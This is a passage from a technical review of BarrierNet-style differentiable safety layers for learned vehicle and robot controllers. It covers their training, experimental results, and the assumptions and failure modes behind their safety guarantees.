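4. Implicit differentiation and backpropagation then update the weights that produce H, F and the gains.

This loss has no term for the proposal. Later papers offer ways to change that, mainly to make training easier. Xiao, Wang and Rus (2024), in *ABNet*, suggest an additional loss that compares the proposal with the expert's control. Xiao, Allen and Rus (2023), in *Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions*, warn that a network is harder to train with the barrier constraints in place, and propose two stages for difficult tasks. The first stage trains the network without the layer, and the second trains only the layer's parameters. In the first stage, the planner has to match the expert on its own, so its proposals should be much like those of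 a planner trained without a filter.

### Merging and navigation

In the merging experiment, vehicles from two roads join a single stream of traffic, and each must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. The layer outputs one control, acceleration, subject to the headway constraint derived above. Xiao, Hasani and colleagues compared ten trained models, which gives some idea of how much the result depends on the training run. The baseline was a fully connected network with no safety layer.

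The fully connected network learned to imitate the expert, but nothing in it enforces the headway rule, which it did not follow reliably. BarrierNet held the headway much closer to the permitted side of the bound. Its headway dipped below 1.8 seconds when the expert itself had driven on the boundary. There b is zero, so the gain has no effect and the car has no margin to absorb an error. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s with b = 0, and the leader starts to brake at 3 m/s² just after the layer issues a command that lasts a tenth of a second. By the next command the follower is 1.5 cm too close. The constraint then makes it restore the gap, but only after the violation. Training on an expert that kept a small margin would probably have produced fewer dips.

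The navigation task has a wheeled robot drive to a destination around a round obstacle. The barrier has relative degree two, so the layer learns two gains. Xiao, Hasani and colleagues compared it with a network whose quadratic program has fixed barrier parameters, a design from Pereira and colleagues in 2020. With the obstacle at its training size, R = 6 m, both layers kept the robot out of it. The fixed filter was the more conservative of the two, while BarrierNet's executed controls followed the expert's more closely. (Tests with larger obstacles raise a separate question, since the layer then has to correct a network trained for a smaller one.)

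Xiao and colleagues later measured this difference in a similar task with noisy inputs. For each of 100 runs, they recorded the lowest value of b, which is the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus the squared radius. The average was 47.8 with fixed gains and 8.0 with BarrierNet. For an obstacle with a 6 m radius, these values would correspond to passing about 3.2 m and 0.6 m from its edge. The robot did not hit the obstacle in any run with either layer.

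The mean squared error against the expert's controls was almost the same, at 0.013 for the fixed gains and 0.014 for BarrierNet. In this task, learning the gains let the robot pass closer to the obstacle but did not make its commands match the expert's better on average. The result was clearer for a simulated robot arm, where the average lowest value of b fell from 6.0 to 0.7 and the error fell from 0.00087 to 0.00023. Both comparisons depend on the choice of fixed gains, since a better constant would leave less unused space.

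### Later variants

#### Steering angles and overtaking

BarrierNet requires the control to enter the dynamics linearly. In the common bicycle model of a car, the heading changes at a rate proportional to the tangent of the steering angle, so the barrier constraint is not linear in that angle and the layer's optimization problem is no longer a quadratic program. Treating the tangent as the control would make the constraint linear, but part of the cost penalizes the angle itself. Xiao and colleagues instead have the network output the rates at which steering and acceleration should change. They differentiate the barrier condition once more, and by the chain rule the result is linear in these rates. The layer corrects the rates, and a numerical solver integrates them into steering and acceleration commands.

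They tested this in simulated highway overtaking, with a network that observes 100 laser distances around the car. It learned from 200 ten-second trajectories generated by a model predictive controller. A negative value of the barrier function means the safety condition is broken. In 100 test scenarios with heavy sensor noise, the lowest value was 0.7 with the layer and −51.6 for a comparable network without it. The controller's lowest value was 4.8, so the trained model came closer to the other vehicle than the controller it had learned from. The model took between 0.006 and 0.038 seconds per step, depending on the solver, while the controller took 1.2 seconds.

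#### Averaging several layers

ABNet runs several BarrierNets side by side, each called a *head*, and executes a weighted average of their outputs, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Averaging safe commands can produce an unsafe one. For example, passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right are both safe, but averaging the two leads to a collision. Because the constraints here are linear, Xiao and colleagues can prove that the average satisfies a barrier constraint whose last gain is the weighted average of the heads' gains. In the car-following example, heads with gains of 0.5 and 2 limit the acceleration to −1.1 and +2.2 m/s². Their equal average is +0.56 m/s², which is the limit for a gain of 1.25. For barriers of higher relative degree, the heads must share all gains except the last, because otherwise they would enforce different conditions.

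The most demanding test used VISTA, a driving simulator built from recordings of real roads. The networks received camera images and had to get past a parked car. Xiao and colleagues ran each model 100 times, then repeated the test with random noise of up to half the image values.

| Model | Crashed | Got past | Crashed, noisy images | Got past, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without a safety layer | 6% | 94% | 31% | 69% |
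| Layer with fixed gains | 4% | 39% | 1% | 37% |
| Single BarrierNet | 3% | 33% | 23% | 37% |
| ABNet with ten heads | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Most runs with a single layer ended with the car stopped in front of the obstacle, because the network had learned to brake hard instead of steering around it. BarrierNet, which learns its gains, got past the obstacle slightly less often than the layer with fixed gains, and it crashed far more often when the images were noisy. Xiao and colleagues attribute the extra crashes to badly learned gains, which make violations between one command and the next more serious. Image noise can't loosen a fixed gain, because the gain doesn't depend on the image.

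ABNet did much better than BarrierNet, but its theorem offers the same kind of guarantee, so the theorem can't explain the difference. Xiao and colleagues credit the steering that ABNet learned, and averaging ten heads also smooths out some of the noise.

#### Learning without an expert

Imitation needs an expert that already satisfies the constraints, which some tasks lack. *Learning Robust and Correct Controllers from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using BarrierNet* (2023) addresses tasks written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements with deadlines, such as "reach the first region within two seconds, reach the second between two and five seconds, and always avoid the obstacles". Training simulates whole trajectories with a known model of the robot and adjusts the network to raise a *robustness* score, which is positive when the trajectory meets the specification.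 In this version, the gains depend on the starting position and stay constant throughout each run.

Liu and colleagues let the gains vary during the run, which exposes a term that the original BarrierNet leaves out. For a barrier of relative degree two with linear α, differentiating ψ₁ = ḃ + p₁b gives the full constraint

b̈ + (p₁ + p₂)ḃ + (p₁p₂ + ṗ₁)b ≥ 0

BarrierNet treats z as constant from one solve to the next, so the ṗ₁ term disappears. In the earlier example of a 5 m minimum gap, with the follower 40 m behind and both gains at 0.2, the acceleration limit was −0.2 m/s². If p₁ is falling by 0.05 per second, including that term lowers the limit to −1.95 m/s². The headway rule doesn't have this problem because its relative degree is one. Liu and colleagues keep the derivative terms and give conditions under which the constraint remains linear in the control.

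Training also rewards the network for keeping the quadratic program solvable. This relies on a theorem that, as long as ψ_(m−1) is positive, a large enough last gain always leaves some permitted control. For a vehicle, however, a control can be permitted now even when the car can no longer brake hard enough to stay safe. For a car 10 m behind its leader and closing at 15 m/s, with a required gap of 5 m, setting both gains to 6 gives an acceleration limit of zero, which any car can meet at that instant. But to keep the required gap, the car would have to brake at 22.5 m/s² or more, over twice what ordinary tyres allow. The theorem also assumes that ψ_(m−1) stays positive, which the training reward encourages but does not enforce.

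In simulations of a point robot, robustness reached about 0.45 with constant gains, 0.6 with varying gains, and 0.7 with varying gains and the feasibility reward. All ten trajectories with varying gains met the specification, but several with constant gains passed through an obstacle, as did several from a network with no barrier layer. The constant gains stayed close to their untrained values during training, which suggests that changing them brought little benefit.

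#### Work in 2026

Recent papers make more of the program trainable. *End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026) uses the whole quadratic program as the policy, rather than only to correct another network's command, so learning can shape its structure for a closed-loop objective. *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* keeps the barrier filter and focuses on making joint training work for larger systems. In the chassis layer of Xiong and colleagues, the correction weights, the barrier gains and a reserve of tyre friction can be trained, although the reference configuration fixes the safety parameters. Unlike changing a gain, lowering the friction reserve would move the safety limit itself, because it would let the car use more of its available grip.

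*Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) uses the name BarrierNet for a different kind of network, which outputs the value of the barrier function and is trained on examples of safe and unsafe states. An error in that network can place an unsafe state inside the learned safe set, and the system could then enter that state even if the constraint were perfectly enforced. In the BarrierNet of Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, engineers write the barrier function by hand, and training can't move the boundary it defines.

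## What the safety guarantee rests on

A car fitted with BarrierNet can still crash, because the safety theorem holds only under certain assumptions. It assumes that the vehicle model is correct, the true state is known, the car starts in a safe state, and the quadratic program has a solution. It also assumes that the layer enforces the constraint at every instant and that the gains vary smoothly. Any of these assumptions can fail on a real road, some far more often than others.

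### Correct dynamics

The barrier condition limits a rate of change predicted by a model. In the car-following example, the model is that the car accelerates and brakes as commanded. On ice with a friction coefficient of about 0.1, however, tyres can slow a car at only about 1 m/s².

With a gain of 0.5, the layer never commands more than 0.8 m/s² of braking in that example, so the ice makes no difference. With a gain of 1, it commands up to 1.1 m/s², which is slightly more than the tyres can deliver, but the car has enough margin to make up the difference. With a gain of 2, the layer starts braking later and needs at least 1.4 m/s², and the car ends up about a metre closer than the headway rule allows. All three gains satisfy the rule on a dry road, so training on dry-road data does not teach the network to avoid the highest one.

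The layer's model calculates the direction of travel from the steering angle and the car's dimensions, so it can't represent a slipping tyre. When Xiao, Wang and colleagues tested their car on a snow-covered track, it was slow to return to the road after passing an obstacle, even with the steering at its left limit, because the tyres slipped in the snow at the roadside.

Xiong and colleagues model a tyre's sideways force as growing in proportion to its slip, whereas the force of a real tyre levels off. They compensate with a separate friction constraint that keeps some grip in reserve, based on estimates of the road friction and the load on each wheel. If hard braking has already used up the available grip, the formula for the remaining sideways force has a negative number under a square root. The software replaces that number with 10⁻⁴, so the program continues as though one per cent of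 the tyre's grip were left. Xiong and colleagues note that this "does not restore physical tire feasibility".

Other remedies include learning the dynamics from data and estimating unknown parameters while the vehicle moves. Xiao, Hasani and colleagues cite examples of both, and note that barrier filters become excessively conservative as the model becomes more uncertain. Yun and colleagues, who have one of the strongest guarantees in this literature, consider formal guarantees generally impossible without some knowledge of the dynamics.

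### Correct state

The layer also needs the positions of the car and the obstacles. In many simulated tests, it gets them directly from the simulator. Xiao, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of getting them from a camera instead.

#### Driving from a camera

The training data began as about two hours of real driving, recorded in different seasons, weather and light. The VISTA simulator then produced new views of the same roads with another car placed in the lane. A model predictive controller with access to the exact positions drove the simulated car, and its commands served as the expert demonstrations. The training set had about 400,000 images.

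From the front camera, the network estimates the car's speed and steering angle, its distance from the lane centre, its heading relative to the road, the distance along the road to the obstacle, and the obstacle's sideways position. The rates of change of the first two, an acceleration and a steering rate, are the proposal. The other four estimates go into the layer's constraints, along with barrier gains from the same network. For an obstacle the barrier is

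b = Δs² + (d − d_obs)² − r²

where Δs is the distance along the road, d and d_obs are the sideways positions of the car and the obstacle, and r is the radius of a disk drawn around the obstacle. The training loss compares all six estimates and the executed control with their true or expert values. Unlike the loss in the original BarrierNet, it therefore also gives the planner direct feedback on the speed and steering angle behind its proposal.

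In VISTA the networks had to get past another car:

| Model | Crash rate | Minimum clearance |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 53% | 0.43 m |
| Safety layer, positions estimated from the camera | 28% | 0.55 m |
| Safety layer, true obstacle information | 3% | 0.61 m |

The layer roughly halved the crash rate. Giving the layer the true obstacle information removed about nine in ten of the remaining crashes, so most of its failures in this test came from wrong inputs. Xiao, Wang and colleagues suggest that the last 3% may come from a mismatch between the modelled and actual dynamics or from motion between time steps.

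The crash rate generally rose with the error in each of the four estimates that the layer uses. It rose most sharply with the error in the obstacle's sideways position, because a large error can put the obstacle on the wrong side of the car. Suppose the car is at the lane centre and the obstacle is 1 m to the left. Moving right raises b. If the network places the obstacle 1 m to the right instead, moving left appears to raise b, so the layer steers the car towards the obstacle.

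#### One error, two failures

Engineers usually add a safety check so that two things must go wrong before an accident happens. If a planner misses one parked car in 100, and an independent sensor also misses one in 100, both miss the same car only once in 10,000. In the camera-based system, one network produces both the proposal and the obstacle positions that the layer uses to check it. If glare hides a parked car, the network may propose driving straight on, and the layer will detect no obstacle. The same miss affects both the proposal and the check, so the combined miss rate stays at one in 100. Giving the layer its own sensor would make the check partly independent again. The test with true obstacle information shows how much an ideal sensor could help.

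Joint training could in principle distort the estimated positions to match the expert's commands. Overestimating a distance loosens the constraint much as raising the gain does, and gradients reach both the distance estimate and the gain. The direct losses on the positions work against this distortion.

Even with the true state, the layer would have had to correct some of the planner's proposals. Xiao, Wang and colleagues observed that the executed control tended to deviate from the proposal when the car was close to an obstacle. They compared trajectories from ten starting positions with and without the layer, and found that the two sets mostly matched at first and separated as the car approached the obstacle. They present the deviation as evidence that the layer is working, and say that avoiding it would take better proposals and better barrier parameters. But it also means that joint training,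 even with direct losses on speed and steering angle, left the planner proposing commands that needed correction where the constraint mattered most.

The real-world tests used a 2019 Lexus on a rural test track. Most obstacles were virtual ones inserted into the camera view, and for safety only a few runs used a real parked car. The network drove from camera images alone, while a satellite positioning system accurate to about a centimetre recorded the car's path. In sharp bends, the car was more likely to leave the road without the lane-keeping constraints. In one obstacle run, the car got past both with and without the layer, but left more room with it. In another, it avoided the car in front only with the layer. These are individual trajectories, and the paper gives no crash rate for the real car.

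#### Allowing for errors in the state

The layer can compensate for an error of known size. If it always overestimates the gap by 3 m in the car-following example, the follower settles 25.8 m behind the leader (a headway of 1.6 seconds) instead of 28.8 m. The layer can prevent this by subtracting 3 m from every measured gap. At a measured gap of 40 m and a gain of 1, this lowers the acceleration limit from 0 to −1.7 m/s², so the car has to start braking earlier.

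Passing an obstacle is harder because the correct side may be unclear when the position is uncertain. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares two existing approaches. One evaluates the barrier condition at the estimated state and tightens it by a safety term, which may be too small when the error is large. The other requires a command that is safe for every state within the error bound. If some of those states require passing on the left and others on the right, the vehicle may hesitate in front of the obstacle.

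Their own filter combines the two. It assumes the worst case for the part of the condition that doesn't depend on the control, but uses the estimated state to work out which way the control moves the vehicle. A second version replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network, which is faster and less cautious but has no formal guarantee. The team tested both on a simulated quadrotor, with 1,000 runs per filter. At the larger of two reported error levels, an ordinary barrier filter was unsafe in 17.7% of runs, while the new filters were never unsafe. An existing filter that covers every possible state was also never unsafe, but it ran out of time in 2% of runs and took 45 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.57 milliseconds for the neural network version.

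The team then ran a four-legged robot through an obstacle course with position errors that grew as it walked. The ordinary filter kept it clear of the obstacles in seven of ten runs, and the learned version in all ten. None of these tests involved a car, and in all of them the filter had a bound on the error. Rober and colleagues prove that their first filter can fail only if the estimate of the control's effect is wrong. In the camera-based system, that estimate changes sign when the network puts the obstacle on the wrong side.

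The perception error of a learned camera system is hard to bound. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) points out that earlier robust filters assume a fixed limit on this error, and addresses camera or sensor inputs unlike those in the training data, for which such a limit may not hold. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (2025) replaces the fixed limit with a probability distribution over states, whose spread depends on where the vehicle is, so its guarantee is probabilistic. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) corrects the perception system's output before the controller uses it. In one example, a network detects lane markings, from which the car computes its distance from the lane centre.

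If perception misses an obstacle entirely, the filter has no estimated position to put a margin around. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that classical barrier filters implicitly assume full perception of the environment, and proposes filters that relax this assumption.

### A safe start

Traffic can put a car outside the safe set without any mistake by its planner. Let the follower drive at 20 m/s when another car cuts in 30 m ahead at 16 m/s. The headway rule requires 36 m, so b jumps to −6 m. The theorem no longer applies, but the layer still computes a limit:

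| Barrier gain p (per second) | Highest acceleration allowed at b = −6 m |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3.9 m/s² |
| 1 | −5.6 m/s² |
| 2 | −8.9 m/s² |

A higher gain lets the car brake later while it is inside the safe set, but requires it to recover faster, and so brake harder, when it is outside. A network that learned its gains from an expert who always kept the required headway has had no examples of driving outside the safe set.

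If the brakes can deliver the command, the shortfall shrinks as 6e^(−pt), where p is the gain. With a gain of 1, it is 0.3 m after three seconds. It never quite reaches zero, so Xiao, Hasani and colleagues warn that this kind of barrier condition doesn't ensure that a violated constraint will eventually hold again. Engineers can reduce such violations by applying the constraint to cars in the next lane before they merge, but the follower will then sometimes brake for a car that stays in its lane.

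### A program with a solution

The layer's program can have no solution if it includes the limits of the brakes. In the ice example with a gain of 2, the headway condition requires braking at 1.4 m/s² at some point, but the tyres can provide only 1 m/s². The program is then *infeasible* if it includes the tyre limit, because no acceleration meets both requirements. If it leaves the limit out, the layer issues a command that the car can't carry out.

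With a single safety constraint a·u ≥ c and an upper and lower limit on each control, infeasibility is easy to detect. If a·u is still below c when every control is set to the limit that makes its contribution largest, no permitted command is safe. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) develops an exact test for this case and a way to compute the solution in a bounded number of steps. A general-purpose solver can also fail for numerical reasons, so its failure does not show whether a safe command exists. The paper's method separates verified commands, cases proved infeasible and unresolved cases.

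A lower gain often prevents the conflict by making the car brake earlier, but sometimes no gain helps. If b is zero, the term containing the gain vanishes, so when the car is closing on its leader at 15 m/s, the headway condition requires braking at 8.3 m/s² whatever the gain. For linear systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions for identifying conflicts that no gain can remove, and shows how to choose the gain in other cases so that the program stays feasible throughout a region.

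#### Relaxed limits and slack

Infeasible programs are a particular problem in training because a program without a solution gives no command to compare with the expert's. Xiao, Wang and colleagues relax or remove the control limits during training and restore them for testing. They require an expert whose commands strictly satisfy both the limits and the safety constraints. A network that has learned to imitate this expert should produce programs that remain feasible once the limits are restored.

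The theorem holds for any weights, but with the control limits restored, the guarantee also requires the program to have a solution, which depends on how well training worked. Xiao, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the program may have none when the network receives inputs that were not in its training data. They suggest deriving a sufficient condition for feasibility and enforcing it with another barrier function.

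Slack variables are another way to keep the program solvable. In the ice example, the layer would brake at the full 1 m/s² and let the headway margin shrink faster than the gain permits. A driver would probably want that, but the headway rule is no longer a hard limit. The violations that matter occur when the constraints conflict, but a quadratic penalty also permits a small violation when none is necessary. With the penalty of 10⁴ from the earlier car-following calculation and a planner that keeps proposing +1 m/s², the car settles about 0.06 millimetres too close, which is harmless.

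Xiong and colleagues give slack to every constraint except the steering limits. They state that the result does not guarantee that the car stays within its handling limits, and their simulated car briefly exceeded those limits in a low-grip turn.

#### Backup manoeuvres

Yun and colleagues avoid infeasibility by building the safe set around a manoeuvre the vehicle can perform. They start with a small *base set*, in which a simple controller can provably keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. A *backup policy* steers the vehicle into this set from outside it. A state counts as safe if the backup policy would bring the vehicle into the base set within a fixed time without breaking a constraint on the way.

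On the icy road, the backup policy could be to brake at 1 m/s² until the follower matches the leader's speed. If the follower starts at 20 m/s behind a leader at 16 m/s, the margin shrinks by 2.4 m over 2.2 seconds before it starts to recover. The follower therefore needs a starting gap of at least 38.4 m. The filter with a gain of 2 begins to brake at 38 m, which is too late.

The layer corrects each proposal so that the backup manoeuvre remains available. The backup policy's own command always satisfies the resulting constraints and respects the control limits, so the layer's optimization problem always has a solution. Yun and colleagues train the backup policy by reinforcement learning. The guarantee does not require proof that the learned policy is good, because any state from which it fails falls outside the safe set. A better policy enlarges that set and gives the planner more freedom.

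In one test, a simulated wheeled vehicle had to stay within 1.8 m of the lane centre, although its reference path swung 2.5 m to either side. It never broke this constraint in 10,000 test episodes spread over ten training runs. The learned backup policy reduced the typical sideways tracking error to 0.53 m, from 0.97 m with a hand-designed one. With the learned policy, a simulated drone near a ceiling could recover from 84% of the relevant states, up from 60%.

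The guarantee still needs an accurate, deterministic model. If the software assumes the car can brake at 6 m/s² but the road is icy, the optimization problem will have a solution at every step until the car is too close to an obstacle to stop in time. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, perception-based constraints and tests on real hardware to future work.

#### Checking enough examples in advance

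Wu and Drgoňa (2026), in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, try to remove the need for a program in the vehicle altogether. They train a controller through a differentiable model of the system and require that, at each step,

h(next state) − (1 − η)·h(current state) > 0

where h plays the role of b and η is a number between 0 and 1. Slack variables soften this condition during training, but all of them must reach zero by the end.

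Suppose the left-hand side of the condition equals r at some training state and changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. The condition then also holds throughout a ball of radius r/L around that state. If the reachable safe states form a closed and bounded set, a finite number of such balls can cover it. Once they do, the controller is safe from every permitted starting point without a filter running.

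The theorem doesn't include a method for finding this finite set of examples, which could be large. With r = 0.2 and L = 4, each ball has a radius of 0.05. Covering a 10-by-10 square would take at least 12,700 of them, and that count grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Wu and Drgoňa leave such counts to future work.

In their simulation, a mobile robot crossed randomly generated maps with obstacles. The share of trajectories that hit an obstacle fell as the number of training maps rose from 100 to 1,000, and reached zero in 1,000 new test maps. This result is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. It also doesn't establish that the training examples covered every reachable state, which the proof requires.

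### Enforcement between time steps

The layer solves its program at intervals, and the car carries out each command until the next one arrives. In the earlier example, a leader that braked at 3 m/s² just after a command left the follower 1.5 cm too close a tenth of a second later. This error grows with the square of the interval. It would be under 2 mm if every frame from the Lexus's 30-frame-per-second camera led to a new command, and 38 cm if commands came every half second.

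A high gain can cause a violation even when the leader holds its speed. If the margin is 10 cm and the gain is 20 per second, the condition allows the margin to shrink at 2 m/s. After one time step of 0.1 seconds, the margin is about −10 cm. The gain should stay below roughly one divided by the time step, or 10 per second here. Wu and Drgoňa's condition builds in this limit, because η corresponds to the gain multiplied by the time step and can't exceed 1.

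A simple remedy for BarrierNet is to choose an expert that keeps some distance from the boundary. Xiao, Hasani and colleagues repeated their merging experiment with a second expert whose headway constraint never became active. All ten models trained on this expert kept the headway above 1.8 seconds, without the earlier dips. They also mention *event-triggered* control, which solves the program again in response to changes in the system rather than at fixed intervals. Yun and colleagues rely on existing results showing that conditions enforced at each time step also keep the vehicle safe between steps, if the control rate is high enough and the dynamics are smooth enough.

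### Smooth gains

Smooth activation functions in the network, such as the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, make the gains vary smoothly with the observation. But the observation itself can change abruptly, as the camera image does when a parked car comes into view from behind a lorry, and the gains may then change abruptly too.

A sudden change matters most for a constraint of relative degree two, such as the obstacle constraint in the camera-based system, because the original BarrierNet omits the rate at which the first gain changes. Xiao, Wang and colleagues show that both gains of this constraint varied as the car passed an obstacle, and that two training runs produced different patterns. If their layer makes the same simplification, it omits the first gain's rate of change when the car is near the obstacle. Including that rate, as Liu and colleagues do, would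 remove the problem. Holding the first gain constant would also remove it, but would make the layer somewhat less flexible.

### A changing number of obstacles

A guarantee for each constraint does not cover an obstacle that has no constraint. The number of constraints in a BarrierNet is fixed before training because the network needs an output for each gain, but the number of cars around a vehicle keeps changing.

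Xiao, Wang and colleagues propose giving the layer N disks, where N is a chosen maximum number of obstacles. The layer sorts the obstacles by distance and covers each with a disk that is larger than the obstacle and shifted to one side, so that the car can pass smoothly. It places spare disks beside the road, where they move with the car and keep it in its lane. When an obstacle appears, a roadside disk moves to cover it, which also lets the car leave the road if it can't otherwise avoid a collision.

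The scheme leaves the farthest obstacles uncovered when there are more than N. Sorting may also cause sudden changes when two cars swap places in the order, because the gains that the network computed for the nearest obstacle then apply to a different car. How much this matters is unknown, because the experiments had only one obstacle at a time and used separate lane-keeping constraints instead of roadside disks.

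## Joint training compared with a filter added afterwards

BarrierNet's safety theorem holds even for a network with random weights, so the filtered car's safety doesn't depend on joint training. While the layer stays on, the main benefit joint training can offer is better driving.

The earlier example with two controls shows where an improvement could come from. The layer enforced the limit 0.6 × acceleration + 0.8 × steering ≤ 1, and turned the proposal (2, 1) into (1.4, 0.2). Suppose the car needs a steering command of 1 to get around an obstacle. A planner trained without the layer goes on proposing (2, 1) and loses four-fifths of its steering. With the layer in training, the gradient along the boundary can move the proposal to about (0.93, 1.8), which the layer turns into (0.33, 1). The car gives up acceleration and keeps its steering. (The new proposal exceeds the limit by exactly as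 much as the old one, so the planner has adapted to the layer without learning the constraint.)

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, use an existing theorem to show the highest reward that reinforcement learning through a filter can achieve. They call a filter perfect if it always keeps the system in states from which it can stay safe, and never changes an action that would do so anyway. A safe policy then passes through the filter unchanged, and any policy becomes safe once filtered. The highest reward with the filter on is therefore the highest that any safe policy can earn, and training can maximize the task reward without a safety term. A policy trained without the filter may earn less than this once the filter is added, because the filter changes actions without accounting for reward lost later. The theorem doesn't give the size of this shortfall, and Zhang and colleagues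 note that their learned filter, built for humanoid robots among other systems, is only approximately perfect.

### Emergency lane changes

Xiong and colleagues measured the difference for a simulated car with front- and rear-wheel steering. Their planner sets the steering, and a separate controller regulates speed. The training data came from a model predictive controller that drove lane changes, slaloms and various turns at 30–60 km/h. The researchers kept only its successful runs, which left 181 trajectories.

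The planner first trains for 160 epochs to imitate the expert's steering, with the safety layer switched off. It trains for another 340 epochs with the layer on and several new losses added to the imitation loss. The team then tested four versions in single and double lane changes at 80–90 km/h, well above the training speeds. Lateral error is the car's distance from the path it should follow.

| Version | Largest lateral error | Mean lateral error | Highest rate of turn |
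|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 0.46 m | 0.12 m | 23.6°/s |
| Planner with a fixed filter | Over 3 m (manoeuvre failed) | – | – |
| Planner with the differentiable layer, no joint training | 1.87 m | 0.50 m | 14.1°/s |
| Full method | 0.34 m | 0.10 m | 25.7°/s |

Adding the differentiable layer to a finished planner quadrupled the largest path-tracking error. The rate of turn also dropped sharply, which suggests that the layer was limiting steering that the manoeuvre needed. This could itself be dangerous, since a car 3 m off its path during an emergency lane change may hit the obstacle it was meant to avoid. The full method tracked the path better than the planner alone, reducing the largest error by about a quarter.

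Comparing the two middle rows doesn't measure the value of differentiability, because differentiability has no effect once training is over. Given the same proposal, state and settings, a differentiable layer and an ordinary filter return the same steering. This holds even though the layer corrects ten commands in a row, because the car carries out only the first, and that correction doesn't depend on the later ones. The gap between 1.87 m and more than 3 m therefore probably comes from different settings. The fixed filter had a barrier gain of 5 and a friction reserve of 0.15. Xiong and colleagues don't list the corresponding values for the differentiable layer or report whether the fixed filter would have been adequate with better tuning.

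It is also unclear which part of the second training stage produced the improvement in the last row. As described earlier, the team froze the part of the network that outputs the layer's settings, and only the lightly weighted slack penalty sent gradients through the quadratic programs. (They kept training the features that feed the frozen part, so the settings may still have shifted as a side effect.)

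The second stage also helped the planner in several other ways. One new loss puts extra weight on imitating the first command, which matters most on the road. Others penalize proposals that would bring the car closer to its handling or tyre limits than the expert came, or that would track a sharp bend badly. These risk and tracking losses use a vehicle model to predict where a proposal leads, so they would work without any safety layer. The paper doesn't specify whether the "planner alone" in the table is the network from the first stage. If it is, it also had less than a third as much training.

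The improvement may therefore come from the added supervision. Repeating the second stage with the gradient through the quadratic programs switched off, and again with no layer at all, could test this, but the ablation includes neither version. It also gives a single figure for each measure with no spread over training runs, so it is hard to tell whether a 12 cm difference would recur if training were repeated. The team's broader tests on new paths, higher speeds and slippery roads compare the full method only with two conventional controllers, so they don't isolate the effect of joint training either.

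### A guard on a frozen planner

An added filter can also help a great deal. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) attached one to TransFuser v6, a driving network that combines camera images, laser scans and radar. They did not retrain the network.

Their guard has five rules, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. Four limit a combined throttle-and-brake command and the fifth limits steering. Because no rule links the two controls, the quadratic program only has to clip each control to its tightest limit. The rules rely mostly on stopping distances instead of barrier functions. For example, a car braking at rate a can stop for a red light at distance d if its speed is at most √(2ad). With braking of 4 m/s² and 20 m to go, the limit is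 12.6 m/s, so a car travelling at 15 m/s has to brake.

The team tested the guard on Fail2Drive, a set of 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard on the same road, but the second has objects with an unfamiliar appearance or arrangement.

| Measure | Planner alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success on unfamiliar routes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
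| Success on familiar routes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collisions with the fixed surroundings | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collisions with vehicles | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

Success on unfamiliar routes rose by 15% in relative terms. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues report up to 53% fewer collisions, which is the figure for pedestrians. Collisions with vehicles fell by about 30%. The success rates for the planner alone come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, not a new run, so some of the difference in success rates could be variation between runs.

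The guard's main drawback was that it made the car drive too slowly on more routes, and the share of routes that timed out rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. On the Bench2Drive benchmark, the planner's success rate fell from 99.0% to 94.8%.

Two differences probably explain why this filter helped while the ones in the lane-change test did harm. First, this filter mostly slows the car down in town, and a slower car can usually still finish its route. The chassis filter limited steering at 85 km/h, and the whole manoeuvre depended on steering. Second, TransFuser v6 failed on almost three in ten unfamiliar routes, so a filter had many failures to prevent, whereas the chassis planner could already complete its lane changes.

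The guard's designers also did by hand some of what joint training is supposed to do. The guard checks only for obstacles close to the planner's intended path. When that path already goes around an obstacle, the guard checks a narrower corridor so that it doesn't block the planner's evasive manoeuvre.

The guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues added can't supply a manoeuvre that the planner never proposed. In one case the planner headed into the oncoming lane, and the guard could only keep the car stopped until time ran out. A planner trained with the guard might have learned to choose a path that the guard would let through. They didn't train a planner this way, so their result shows that an added filter can work well, but not whether joint training would have worked better.

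### Matched comparisons on drones

Studies of drones isolate the effect of training with the filter more clearly. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a small quadrotor to fly a figure of eight. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so perfect tracking would have violated them. A predictive safety filter corrected the drone's commands by searching for a sequence of future commands that leads to a safe set of states. The training did not pass gradients through this filter.

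The training differed from ordinary training in three ways. The drone carried out the filtered command, its reward fell in proportion to the square of the filter's correction, and each episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe path. After training, the drone was compared with one trained in the ordinary way, with the filter on for both.

In simulation, the three changes together raised the total reward by up to 7.3% over training with no safety measures. The advantage was only 2.0% over a simpler baseline, in which Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained without the filter but subtracted a fixed penalty for each constraint violation. On the real drone, the two figures were 20% and 1.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving the policy some information about the constraint, which a penalty does without a filter in the training loop.

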